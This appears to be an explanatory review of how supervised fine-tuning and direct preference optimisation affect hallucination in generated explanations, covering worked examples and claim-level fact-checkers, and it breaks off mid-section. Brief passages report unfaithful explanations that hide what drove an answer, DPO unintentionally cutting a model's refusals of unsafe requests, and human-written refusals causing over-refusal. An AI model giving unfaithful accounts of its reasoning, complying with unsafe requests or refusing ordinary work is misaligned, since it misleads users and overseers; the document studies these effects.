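# Preference optimisation and hallucination in generated explanations: training, measurement and evidence

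## Generated explanations, hallucination and supervised fine-tuning

A generated explanation, or rationale, is text in which a language model gives reasons for an answer, a label or a decision. Developers commonly train models to write explanations by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes example texts more probable. Many then add preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of responses, one better and one worse. Its best-known form is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Developers use preference optimisation partly in the hope of reducing hallucinations, which are statements that a model presents as fact but that are false or unsupported by the given source or reliable evidence.

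The explanation may come before or after the answer. In *Elicit and Enhance*, Mu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason through medical cases, including scans, before answering. They point out that a correct answer can follow from faulty logic or fabricated medical content. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) had models answer a multiple-choice question and then explain the answer. In fact-checking, a system labels a claim true or false and gives evidence for the label. For law, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a judge who reads a model's prediction about reoffending, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

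### One question, five explanations

Suppose a model is asked why a sealed bag of crisps swells on an aeroplane, picks "lower air pressure in the cabin" from a list of options, and then has to justify the choice. According to The Conversation, airliners hold their cabins at the air pressure found 5,000 to 8,000 feet up, which is lower than at sea level. The thinner air presses less on the packet, as Windows to the Universe's *Atmospheric Pressure* explains, so the gas inside can expand.

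| Version | Explanation | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The factory sealed the bag near sea level. During the flight the cabin air is thinner and presses on the bag less. The gas inside pushes outwards harder than the cabin air pushes in, so the bag swells. | Nothing |
| One false claim | The factory sealed the bag near sea level. During the flight the cabin air drops to the same pressure as the air outside the aircraft. The gas inside pushes outwards harder than the cabin air pushes in, so the bag swells. | Factuality |
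| True but disordered | So the bag swells. The gas inside pushes outwards harder than the cabin air pushes in. The factory sealed the bag near sea level. During the flight the cabin air is thinner and presses on the bag less. | Coherence |
| True but beside the point | Airliners pressurise their cabins. The air at 30,000 feet offers only about a third of the oxygen available at sea level, so pressurisation keeps the passengers safe. | Relevance |
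| True and clear, but not what drove the answer | The same words as the sound version. The model, however, picked its answer because the user had written "I think it's the pressure". | Faithfulness to the model |

Factuality is the degree to which the statements in an explanation are true or supported by a named source. The claim about outside pressure is badly wrong, because the pressure outside at 30,000 feet is about a third of that at sea level, and people in a cabin at that pressure would need oxygen masks. Yet the argument reads as smoothly as before. If anything, the swelling seems easier to understand, and a reader who doesn't already know how cabins work has no reason to question the claim.

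Coherence is how well the parts of an explanation follow from one another without contradiction. The disordered version contains exactly the same claims as the sound one, so a checker that assessed each claim separately would pass them all. Coherence and factuality overlap more than the table suggests, because a misplaced "so" or "therefore" can add a false causal claim.

Relevance is how far the content bears on the answer it is meant to justify. The passage about oxygen is true and orderly, and it mentions pressurisation, but it does not address the bag.

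Faithfulness to the model is whether an explanation reflects what actually drove the model's answer. It can't be judged from the text alone, since a faithful explanation and an unfaithful one can be identical. To test it here, one would have to delete the user's remark and see whether the answer changed. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and argue that human ratings can measure only plausibility. They also note that training a text generator on written explanations doesn't guarantee faithfulness to the model, and supervised fine-tuning on good explanations is exactly this kind of training.

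Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. They asked other models to predict how the tested model would answer a slightly altered question, with and without its original explanation. The explanations closed between 11 and 37 per cent of the gap between predictions made without them and perfect prediction. But in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, swerving would kill four women and driving on would kill four men. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

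That is decent evidence that explanations carry some information about the model, though how much is open to dispute. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that genuine introspection is unlikely, and that standard tests suit these explanations badly because the same model can give different answers and reasons on repeated runs. All such tests are proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Admoni and colleagues compared which input words influenced the answer with which influenced the explanation, and found that the two matched about equally well whether the answer was right or wrong. On one set of commonsense questions, the rank correlation (multiplied by 100) for their larger model was 18.6 for correct answers and 18.2 for incorrect ones. So a method that makes explanations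 more accurate need not make them more faithful to the model.

### Errors against the world and errors against a source

A statement can be wrong about the world or about a document the model was supposed to follow. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that a fictional character has no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but one who works on open question answering would not.

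The crisps example raises the same difficulty. An explanation that described the cabin pressure as equivalent to that at 6,000 feet would agree with The Conversation but contradict Windows to the Universe, which gives about 8,000. If the explanation added that manufacturers fill crisp bags with nitrogen, that claim would be true, but neither article would support it. The usual terms are intrinsic hallucination, for output that contradicts the source, and extrinsic hallucination, for output that nobody can verify from the source. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) points out that extrinsic hallucinations can be true.

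Definitions differ on whether to count them as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues propose that evaluators first name a reference (a document, a database, the real world) and a rule for settling conflicts between sources, then mark each claim true, false or unknown. Only a false claim makes the response a hallucination, so if the two articles are the reference, the nitrogen claim would be marked unknown and would not count. The wider definition given above counts it when the task was to explain from the source. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reserves "factuality" for checks against an outside authority and "hallucination" for a mismatch with the evidence the model was meant to use.

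The words "presents as fact" also matter, because a hedged claim such as "I am not sure, but the cabin may be at outside pressure" at least warns the reader. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers on text hallucination from five major conferences and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. A single error rate will therefore not show whether a reported fall in hallucination means that a model states fewer falsehoods or that it hedges differently.

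### What supervised fine-tuning rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a prompt $x$ and an example text $y$, here a question and a good explanation. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability it gives the whole example is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) sets it out, is the negative logarithm of that product, which works out as a sum over the tokens:

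$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln \pi_\theta(y_i \text{ given } x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model, $\theta$ is the set of the model's adjustable parameters, and $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the example. Training changes $\theta$ to reduce the loss, which makes the example more probable.

The formula has no term for truth. Suppose the training example continues "the cabin air presses on the bag" with "less", and the model gives "less" a probability of 0.5, "more" 0.2 and "weakly" 0.2. The loss on this token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The gradient raises the raw score of "less" in proportion to 0.5, the amount by which its probability falls short of one, and lowers the scores of "more" and "weakly" in proportion to 0.2 each. Both scores are lowered equally, although "more" is false and "weakly" is a fair paraphrase. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee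 and Thorne, 2024) describes this as the absence of any direct penalty on rejected text. There is an indirect penalty, because probabilities must sum to one, but it applies to everything that differs from the example.

Even the indirect penalty can disappear over whole passages. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred responses from a dataset of human preferences about dialogue, and tracked the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses. Both rose together, and some rejected responses became more probable than the preferred ones. The dataset did not pair true statements with false ones, so this is only indirect evidence about hallucination. But the same effect should occur with explanations. The false crisp explanation shares its first and last sentences, vocabulary and confident tone with the sound one, so training on the sound version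 should make most of the false one more probable.

Training on accurate examples does not eliminate hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues on statistical grounds that the training objectives would produce errors even if the data contained none. Long explanations add another difficulty because the model always predicts the next token after a correct beginning during training, but continues from its own words in use. If it has already written that the cabin is at outside pressure, it has had no training examples of how to recover. Mu and colleagues give this as a reason why fine-tuning on reasoning often increases hallucination.

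### Imitating facts the model does not know

A good explanation written by an expert may contain facts that the model did not learn in pre-training, its initial training on a large body of text. Researchers had long suspected that training on such facts teaches a model to assert things it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in a controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question under many different prompts and classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with varying shares of unknown facts.

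The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did little harm while most remained unlearned, but as the model learned more of them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly linearly. Stopping training early largely avoided this damage. The effect is clearest in a model trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on test questions that the original model had reliably answered fell from 95.6 per cent at the early stopping point to 55.8 per cent after 50 passes through the data.

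Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a model that cannot connect a question to its answer can still lower the loss by learning what sort of answer unfamiliar questions tend to get. They call this a "blind guess". When the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions in the training set had only B or C as answers, in equal numbers, the model's answers to unfamiliar test questions moved towards an even split between B and C. When they labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that answer to unfamiliar test questions. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" labels at random did not have this effect. By the same logic, a model trained on confident, detailed explanations of things it does not know should learn to explain such things confidently and in detail.

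Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the damage in newer models. Accuracy on facts the model had known fell by about 15 percentage points, with no such drop when they trained on known facts alone. To test whether the model's habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer could explain this, they taught a model up to a million invented facts placing locations in countries. Some locations had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If the habit were to blame, both kinds should do similar harm. At a million facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by 0 to 4 points with the codes. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar facts already stored. Penalising the model for drifting from the output of an earlier, frozen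 copy of itself cut the original 15-point loss to about 2 points.

This does not refute Kang and colleagues, because Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of facts the model once had, while Kang and colleagues looked at what a model says when it never had the fact. Explanations can fail in both ways. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence closest to explanations, because it includes tasks in which the model writes out short reasoning steps. Training on one such task with unfamiliar facts hurt performance on other reasoning tasks and on plain questions. In the question-answering tests, the damage was worst when a whole type of fact, such as everyone's university subject, was new to the model. Training on a small number of known facts late in the process reversed much of the damage.

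Most of these experiments used small models and short answers, so the size of the effect in long explanations from today's largest models is uncertain. Its direction has held up well, including in longer text. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on more accurate biographies, written with the help of retrieved documents, left it slightly less factual than fine-tuning it on its own biographies. Choosing the most accurate explanations is therefore not enough, because the same text can be safe for a model that has already learned the facts in it and harmful for one that has not.

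### With and without the rejected examples

Preference training pairs each chosen explanation with a rejected one, such as the sound version with the outside-pressure one. The loss depends on how strongly the model favours the chosen text over the rejected text, so the false sentence also provides a training signal.

Testing whether that signal helps requires training the same model on the same good explanations, once with the rejected examples and once without, then checking whether the version that saw them makes fewer factual errors and writes better structured explanations. Many published results do not isolate this effect, because they apply DPO to a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning and compare the result with that earlier model. The gain could then come from extra training or better chosen texts as easily as from the contrast with rejected examples.

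*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) compares these methods for code completion, where a hallucination is invented code. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen completions alone matched the best method that also used the rejected ones, while DPO on the same pairs collapsed. This shows that rejected examples don't always help. The result may not transfer to explanations, because running on too long does less harm in an explanation than when filling a gap in code, and because the researchers selected their examples with unusual care.

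## How direct preference optimisation learns from pairs of explanations

Before DPO, developers usually trained on pairs of chosen and rejected text in two stages, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained a separate reward model to score text, then trained the language model to write text that scored well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can do both with a single loss.

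### From preferences to a loss

The derivation begins with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for the outcome of comparisons. It assumes that every text $y$ has a hidden score $r(y)$, called its reward, and that the gap between two texts' scores determines how often people prefer one to the other. Let $y_c$ be the chosen text and $y_r$ the rejected one. Both answer the same prompt, so the formulas below omit it.

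$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \frac{e^{r(y_c)}}{e^{r(y_c)} + e^{r(y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(y_c) - r(y_r)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 1.5 gives about 0.82. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability.

The next ingredient is the goal of RLHF, which is to find the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is a positive number $\beta$ multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution:

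$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The ideal model $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each text by a factor that grows with the reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward makes a text about 2.7 times as probable relative to the others, compared with about 1.1 times when $\beta$ is 1. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one, but computing $Z$ is infeasible in practice because it requires a sum over every possible response.

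DPO avoids the sum by turning the equation round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

$Z$ depends only on the prompt, so it adds the same amount to the scores of both explanations, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only their difference. It therefore cancels. What remains of a text's reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the text is than it was under the reference model. The last step replaces the ideal model with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and looks for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable:

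$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\ln \sigma(\beta m)$$

$$m = \big[\ln \pi_\theta(y_c) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)\big] - \big[\ln \pi_\theta(y_r) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)\big]$$

The margin $m$ is the change in the chosen text's log-probability minus the change in the rejected text's. Training averages the loss over all pairs. Like the supervised loss, this loss has no term for truth, so any information about truth has to come from the person or program that chose between the texts.

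### A worked example

Suppose the chosen text is the correct explanation of the swelling crisp bag, the rejected text is the version with the false claim about outside pressure, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The log-probabilities are large negative numbers because any particular passage of several dozen words is unlikely.

| | Log-probability of chosen | Log-probability of rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
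| Reference model | −60 | −58 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After training | −62 | −75 | 15 | 0.201 |
| Another possible result | −50 | −63 | 15 | 0.201 |

Training starts from the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. After training, the log-probability of the chosen text has fallen by 2 and that of the rejected text by 17. The margin is now −2 − (−17) = 15, and the loss is −ln σ(1.5), or about 0.201. This is good progress by the standard of DPO, even though the chosen explanation is only about a seventh as probable as before and the supervised loss on it would have risen from 60 to 62. Most developers would much prefer the result in the last row, which has the same DPO loss.

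Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ on both. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is 0.5 at the start of training, about 0.18 at a margin of 15, and 0.82 at a margin of −15, where the model ranks the pair wrongly. The updates are therefore strongest on wrongly ranked pairs. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

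"Wrongly" here means relative to the reference model. If the sound explanation's log-probability stayed at −60 and the false one's fell from −58 to −59, the margin would be positive, but the model would still be more likely to write the false explanation.

In the loss, $\beta$ controls how large the margin on a pair must grow before training on that pair has little further effect. At a margin of 15, a $\beta$ of 0.5 puts the loss below 0.001, and the pair produces almost no further updates. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, the loss is still 0.387 and the updates continue, so a small $\beta$ lets the model drift further from the reference model.

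### When the chosen explanation becomes less probable

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen text's probability. Since probabilities sum to one, other texts must become more probable. The paper calls the displacement benign if those texts are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite.

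They produced the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement, and DPO trained it to prefer "No" to "Never". In the small model OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. This happens because a model picks its next word by comparing its internal state with a stored vector for each word. Training on this pair moves the state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Much of what the two words share, including their negative meaning, cancels out, so what remains can point towards unrelated or opposite words.

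For longer texts, their theory predicts more displacement when the model's internal states for the two responses are similar. They turned this similarity into a score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by severity of displacement, and training on low-scoring pairs made the chosen responses more probable. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the severity of displacement.

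In the most worrying result, DPO made a model refuse fewer unsafe requests, although the training was meant to make it refuse more. Before DPO, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4 per cent of the unsafe training prompts. The researchers sampled two responses from it for each prompt and preferred refusals to non-refusals, but for more than 70 per cent of the prompts both responses were refusals. After DPO, the model refused only 33.4 per cent of the training prompts, and its refusal rate fell by a similar amount on held-out test prompts.

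A sound explanation and a copy with one false sentence may be such a pair. If the sound version becomes less probable, the probability may shift to an accurate paraphrase or to another false explanation of why the bag swells, and the DPO loss is the same in both cases. This risk is inferred from other tasks, since none of these experiments counted factual errors in explanations. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well.

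Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied where the lost probability goes, and their conclusions are consistent with these findings. Lowering a word's probability reverses the supervised update. The word's raw score falls, and the scores of all other words rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable of them gains most.

Suppose a rejected explanation says that cabin air drops to the pressure found at 30,000 feet. Suppose also that the model gives "30,000" a probability of 0.01 at that point, with 0.70 for "10,000", 0.20 for "8,000" and 0.09 for "6,000". One update of size 1 against "30,000" produces these changes:

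| Next word | Before | After | True of airliner cabins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.80 | No |
| 8,000 | 0.20 | 0.14 | Yes |
| 6,000 | 0.09 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 30,000 | 0.01 | 0.002 | No |

The update lowered the probability of the false figure it targeted by less than 0.01, while a more probable false figure gained 0.10, mostly taken from the true ones. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and it is worst when the rejected word was already improbable. Full DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen text, which can change this result, but once the two texts have diverged, that push acts mainly on other positions.

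They tested for the effect in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters by tracking the probability of many kinds of response during DPO, including paraphrases of the chosen text. All of these became less probable, except the text formed by taking the model's most probable word at each step, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63. This reinforces whatever output was already most probable, true or false, and may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

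Their analysis also suggests how supervised fine-tuning could cause hallucination. As training went on, models assigned more probability to good answers to *other* training questions. A model might then explain the crisp bag with facts from an explanation of why ears pop. They measured probabilities and did not count false statements, so the link to hallucination remains a hypothesis.

Without a change to the loss, chosen responses that lose probability during training tend to keep losing it. When *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) trained a Llama 3 model to summarise Reddit posts, 99.99 per cent of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass through the data lost more in the second. With a modified loss, the figure was 10.91 per cent.

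A common remedy is to add a supervised term that keeps the chosen text probable. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports little decline with such a term, but did not test the same training without it. In the refusal experiment, the supervised term prevented the drop, but keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar responses raised refusals more than adding the term did.

Ren and Sutherland included the rejected texts in supervised fine-tuning so that they would no longer be improbable when DPO began. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained the usual way 69 per cent of the time, and Claude preferred them 60 per cent of the time. This looks risky for factual explanations because it first teaches the model to write false explanations.

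### One label for a whole explanation

DPO applies one label to a whole text. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note that if a long chain of reasoning contains a single mistake, the loss penalises the whole chain.

In the crisps pair, both versions open with the same sentence about the factory. Its probability is the same in both, so it cancels out of the margin and contributes nothing to the gradient. Both versions also close with the same sentence, about the gas pushing outwards, but different words precede it in each. DPO makes this sentence more probable after the true claim about cabin air and less probable after the false one, although it is true in both places.

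Most real pairs are less clear-cut, because a single explanation can contain both true and false sentences. A rejected explanation might contain nine true sentences and one false one, and DPO lowers the probability of all ten. A chosen explanation might contain one error where the rejected one contains three, and DPO raises the probability of that error too. Some of this should average out over a large dataset, because DPO both raises and lowers the probability of a true statement that appears equally often in chosen and rejected explanations. Mask-DPO, a sentence-level variant, addresses the problem directly.

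Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that a low-quality chosen response does more harm than a high-quality rejected one. A model has many good ways to answer, so making a few of them less likely does little damage, whereas making a bad answer more likely takes probability from good ones. In their experiments with a very small model, low-quality data hurt DPO more than RLHF. They address this by dropping a pair whenever a reward model scores the model's own response above the chosen one.

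Their reassurance about good rejected text does not hold when such text is common. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) first trained a Llama 3 model on text about 265 articles. They then built pairs with a reference answer as the chosen text and the model's own answer as the rejected one. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed only in style. DPO with the original paper's settings reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the articles from 56.2 to 52.8 per cent, and even the best alternative settings left it roughly unchanged. On a second test, of facts that change over time, 85 per cent of the rejected answers were correct, and DPO cut accuracy from 88.5 to 73.8 per cent.

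Yamamoto and Kawahara then used a language model to find the pairs whose rejected answer was correct, and trained on those pairs with the preference reversed. They weighted the pairs so that the two groups' effects on style would cancel out. Accuracy rose to 59.2 per cent on the articles, at the best point in training, and to 98.2 per cent on the changing facts. The results show that true statements in rejected text can make a model lose knowledge it had just acquired. Because the tests scored answers, they do not show how many errors an explanation would contain.

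*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) truncated the responses in a preference dataset to 40 or 50 per cent of their length and found that DPO worked almost as well as with the full responses. The test measured general preference for the model's responses, but if the same holds for explanations, a false conclusion in the last paragraph might make little difference to what the model learns.

### Length and style as shortcuts

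The DPO loss falls whenever the model learns to tell chosen from rejected text, however it does so. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) distinguishes core features, which people care about, from spurious features, which happen to accompany them. Both contribute to the difference in reward, so DPO can reduce its loss through either.

Length is the best-documented shortcut. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO on a dataset of dialogues and a dataset of summaries. The preferred responses were on average only about 5 per cent longer than the others in the dialogue data and 8 per cent longer in the summary data. Yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of the training data, and longer still with a smaller $\beta$.

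The form of the loss contributes to this. A text's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a shift of 0.1 per token changes the total by 20 for a 200-token text and by 5 for a 50-token one. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO is sensitive to length, and its corrected version of DPO produced answers 10 to 40 per cent shorter while performing better. Park and colleagues added a term that weakens the update when the chosen text is longer than the rejected one and strengthens it when the chosen text is shorter. At comparable lengths, this improved win rates by up to 20 per cent.

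A longer explanation usually contains more claims, so it can contain more false ones even if each claim is just as reliable. However, correcting for length can make the output too short. When Yamamoto and Kawahara tried an existing length-corrected form of DPO, accuracy rose slightly, but the model's output shrank to a two-word answer with no explanation.

Style is harder to remove because it has so many parts. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examined pairs in which one fixed model always wrote the chosen text and another always wrote the rejected text. They proved that the accuracy with which a single feature identifies the chosen text is

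$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of the two models' texts that have the feature. If the first model uses bold headings in 90 per cent of its explanations and the second in 20 per cent, headings alone identify the chosen text 85 per cent of the time. More data does not help, because every new pair carries the same clue.

In their data, a larger model from the Gemma 2 family wrote the longer response in 87 per cent of comparisons with a smaller one. Two OLMo 2 pairings had no such length bias, but style still indicated which model had written a response. On maths problems, a simple classifier given only formatting separated chosen from rejected text with a score of 83 per cent for one pairing and 100 per cent for another, where 50 per cent is chance.

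Curci and colleagues then trained the small OLMo 2 model for which the original dataset was designed. Training on responses from many models, ranked by a model judge, raised its average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while training on responses from fixed pairings lowered it by 0.1 points. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the gains were 4.5 and 0.3 points respectively. They did not remove the style features and retrain, so the evidence that style caused the shortfall is circumstantial. In a further test, mixing responses from nine models without a judge gave better results than fixed pairings for three of the four models they trained, as their theory predicts, but it recovered only part of the difference.

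Using a judge to choose the preferred response adds the judge's biases to the training data. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposed pairing a larger model's response with a smaller model's and treating the larger model's as preferred. A model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote about 200 characters more per response than one trained on these pairs.

### Ways to build a pair

Developers have several ways of obtaining a better and a worse explanation, and each leaves clues that have nothing to do with accuracy.

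| Chosen and rejected text | Intended lesson | What it can teach by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written and machine-written | Explain as an expert would | Human length and phrasing; avoidance of true statements in the machine's text |
| Best and worst of the model's own samples | Prefer the better of the things the model already says | The scorer's tastes, such as a liking for length; displacement when the two samples are alike |
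| Explanation with a right answer and one with a wrong answer | Reason towards correct answers | False reasoning that happened to end well; avoidance of sound steps that came before a slip |
| Sound text and a corrupted copy | Avoid a particular error | Traces of the corruption method; displacement, because the texts are nearly the same |

Pairs based on right and wrong answers are easy to produce when a program can check the answers, but correctness may not be what the model mainly learns from them. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tested this on 3,500 maths problems, with pairs in all four combinations of right and wrong answers. Every combination raised the score from about 71.1 per cent to between 71.9 and 73.0 per cent, even when both answers were wrong or when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right.

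A corrupted copy keeps the length, layout and most of the wording of the original explanation, so the model can't use the easiest shortcuts to tell the two apart, and the false sentence is the main difference between them. But if the model would hardly ever write the false sentence, lowering its probability teaches the model little and risks the squeezing effect.

Pairs of any of these types can use the model's own samples or text from elsewhere. The original DPO procedure samples both responses from the supervised model. When developers use an existing dataset instead, Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning on its chosen responses first, to bring the reference model closer to the data. Text from elsewhere is often improbable under the model, which makes squeezing worst. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) notes that published results conflict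 on how much the source matters, but favours the model's own samples, even mediocre ones.

In *Index SLM Technical Report*, from the video platform Bilibili, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first used human-written refusals as the chosen responses to unsafe requests. Their model assigned these refusals low probability, and training on them made it refuse too much and forget other abilities. The side effects disappeared when they prompted the model to write the refusals itself. Expert explanations could cause similar problems, especially if they contain facts the model never learned. This is consistent with the finding by Lin and colleagues that a model stayed more factual when fine-tuned on biographies it had written itself.

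DPO can still fail when the model itself wrote the training responses. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the refusal rate collapsed after training on such pairs, and in Yamamoto and Kawahara's work, DPO suppressed correct answers that the model had written. Sampling also cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. If every explanation it produces wrongly puts the cabin at outside pressure, the best one will contain that error, and DPO will still treat it as the preferred explanation.

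## Checking the facts in an explanation claim by claim

The DPO loss has no term for factual accuracy, so a separate fact check is needed to label the training pairs and later to evaluate the trained model. A single verdict on a whole explanation is too coarse for either purpose, because most explanations mix true and false statements. Claim-level scoring involves splitting the text into claims, checking each one and counting how many pass.

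### From text to score

Most current checkers build on *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which was applied to biographies written by language models. It checks each fact separately because about 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported information. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) extended the method to other subjects in 2024. Later that year, *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapted it to texts that mix facts with opinion, advice and examples.

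| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the text | Takes every piece of information | Takes every piece of information | Takes only claims that evidence could settle |
| Make each claim stand alone | No such step | Rewrites vague references, then drops claims it rates irrelevant | Reads the neighbouring sentences while splitting |
| Find evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search |
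| Decide | Supported or not | Supported or not | Supported or not |
| Aggregate | Share of claims supported | Balance of that share against a target number of claims | The same, with a target for each kind of question |

To check the crisps explanation that wrongly puts the cabin at outside pressure, a language model first splits it into claims such as "the factory sealed the bag near sea level" and "the gas inside pushes outwards harder than the cabin air pushes in". The second claim makes a poor search query because it mentions neither crisps nor an aeroplane, so it needs rewriting. The checker then retrieves evidence for each claim, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports it. The claim about outside pressure should fail at this point. If the text yields five claims and the evidence supports four, its FActScore is 0.80.

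Each revision fixed a fault in the version before. FActScore could extract "His notable film credits include The Game" without recording whose credits they were. SAFE added the rewriting step to fix this, but kept FActScore's splitting prompt almost unchanged and still extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number". It also split one sentence about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, which gives that sentence extra weight in the score. When three raters compared lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements, although the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check.

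FActScore also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these assumptions fairly well, but explanations violate the second. A mistake about where the factory sealed the bag lowers the score as much as the mistake about cabin pressure, though the one about cabin pressure damages the reader's understanding far more.

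FActScore and VeriScore were both still in use in 2025 and 2026. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) evaluates with the original VeriScore and trains with a parallel version that takes under 5 seconds per response instead of about 2 minutes. *VeriFastScore* (2025) also aims to speed up VeriScore, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore. SAFE remains in use partly through its scoring formula, which VeriScore adopted. SAFE's choice of search engine may matter less, since *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia and its counts of supported and unsupported claims still correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82.

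### Precision and the number of claims

If a text contains $N$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, its precision is

$$P = \frac{S}{N}$$

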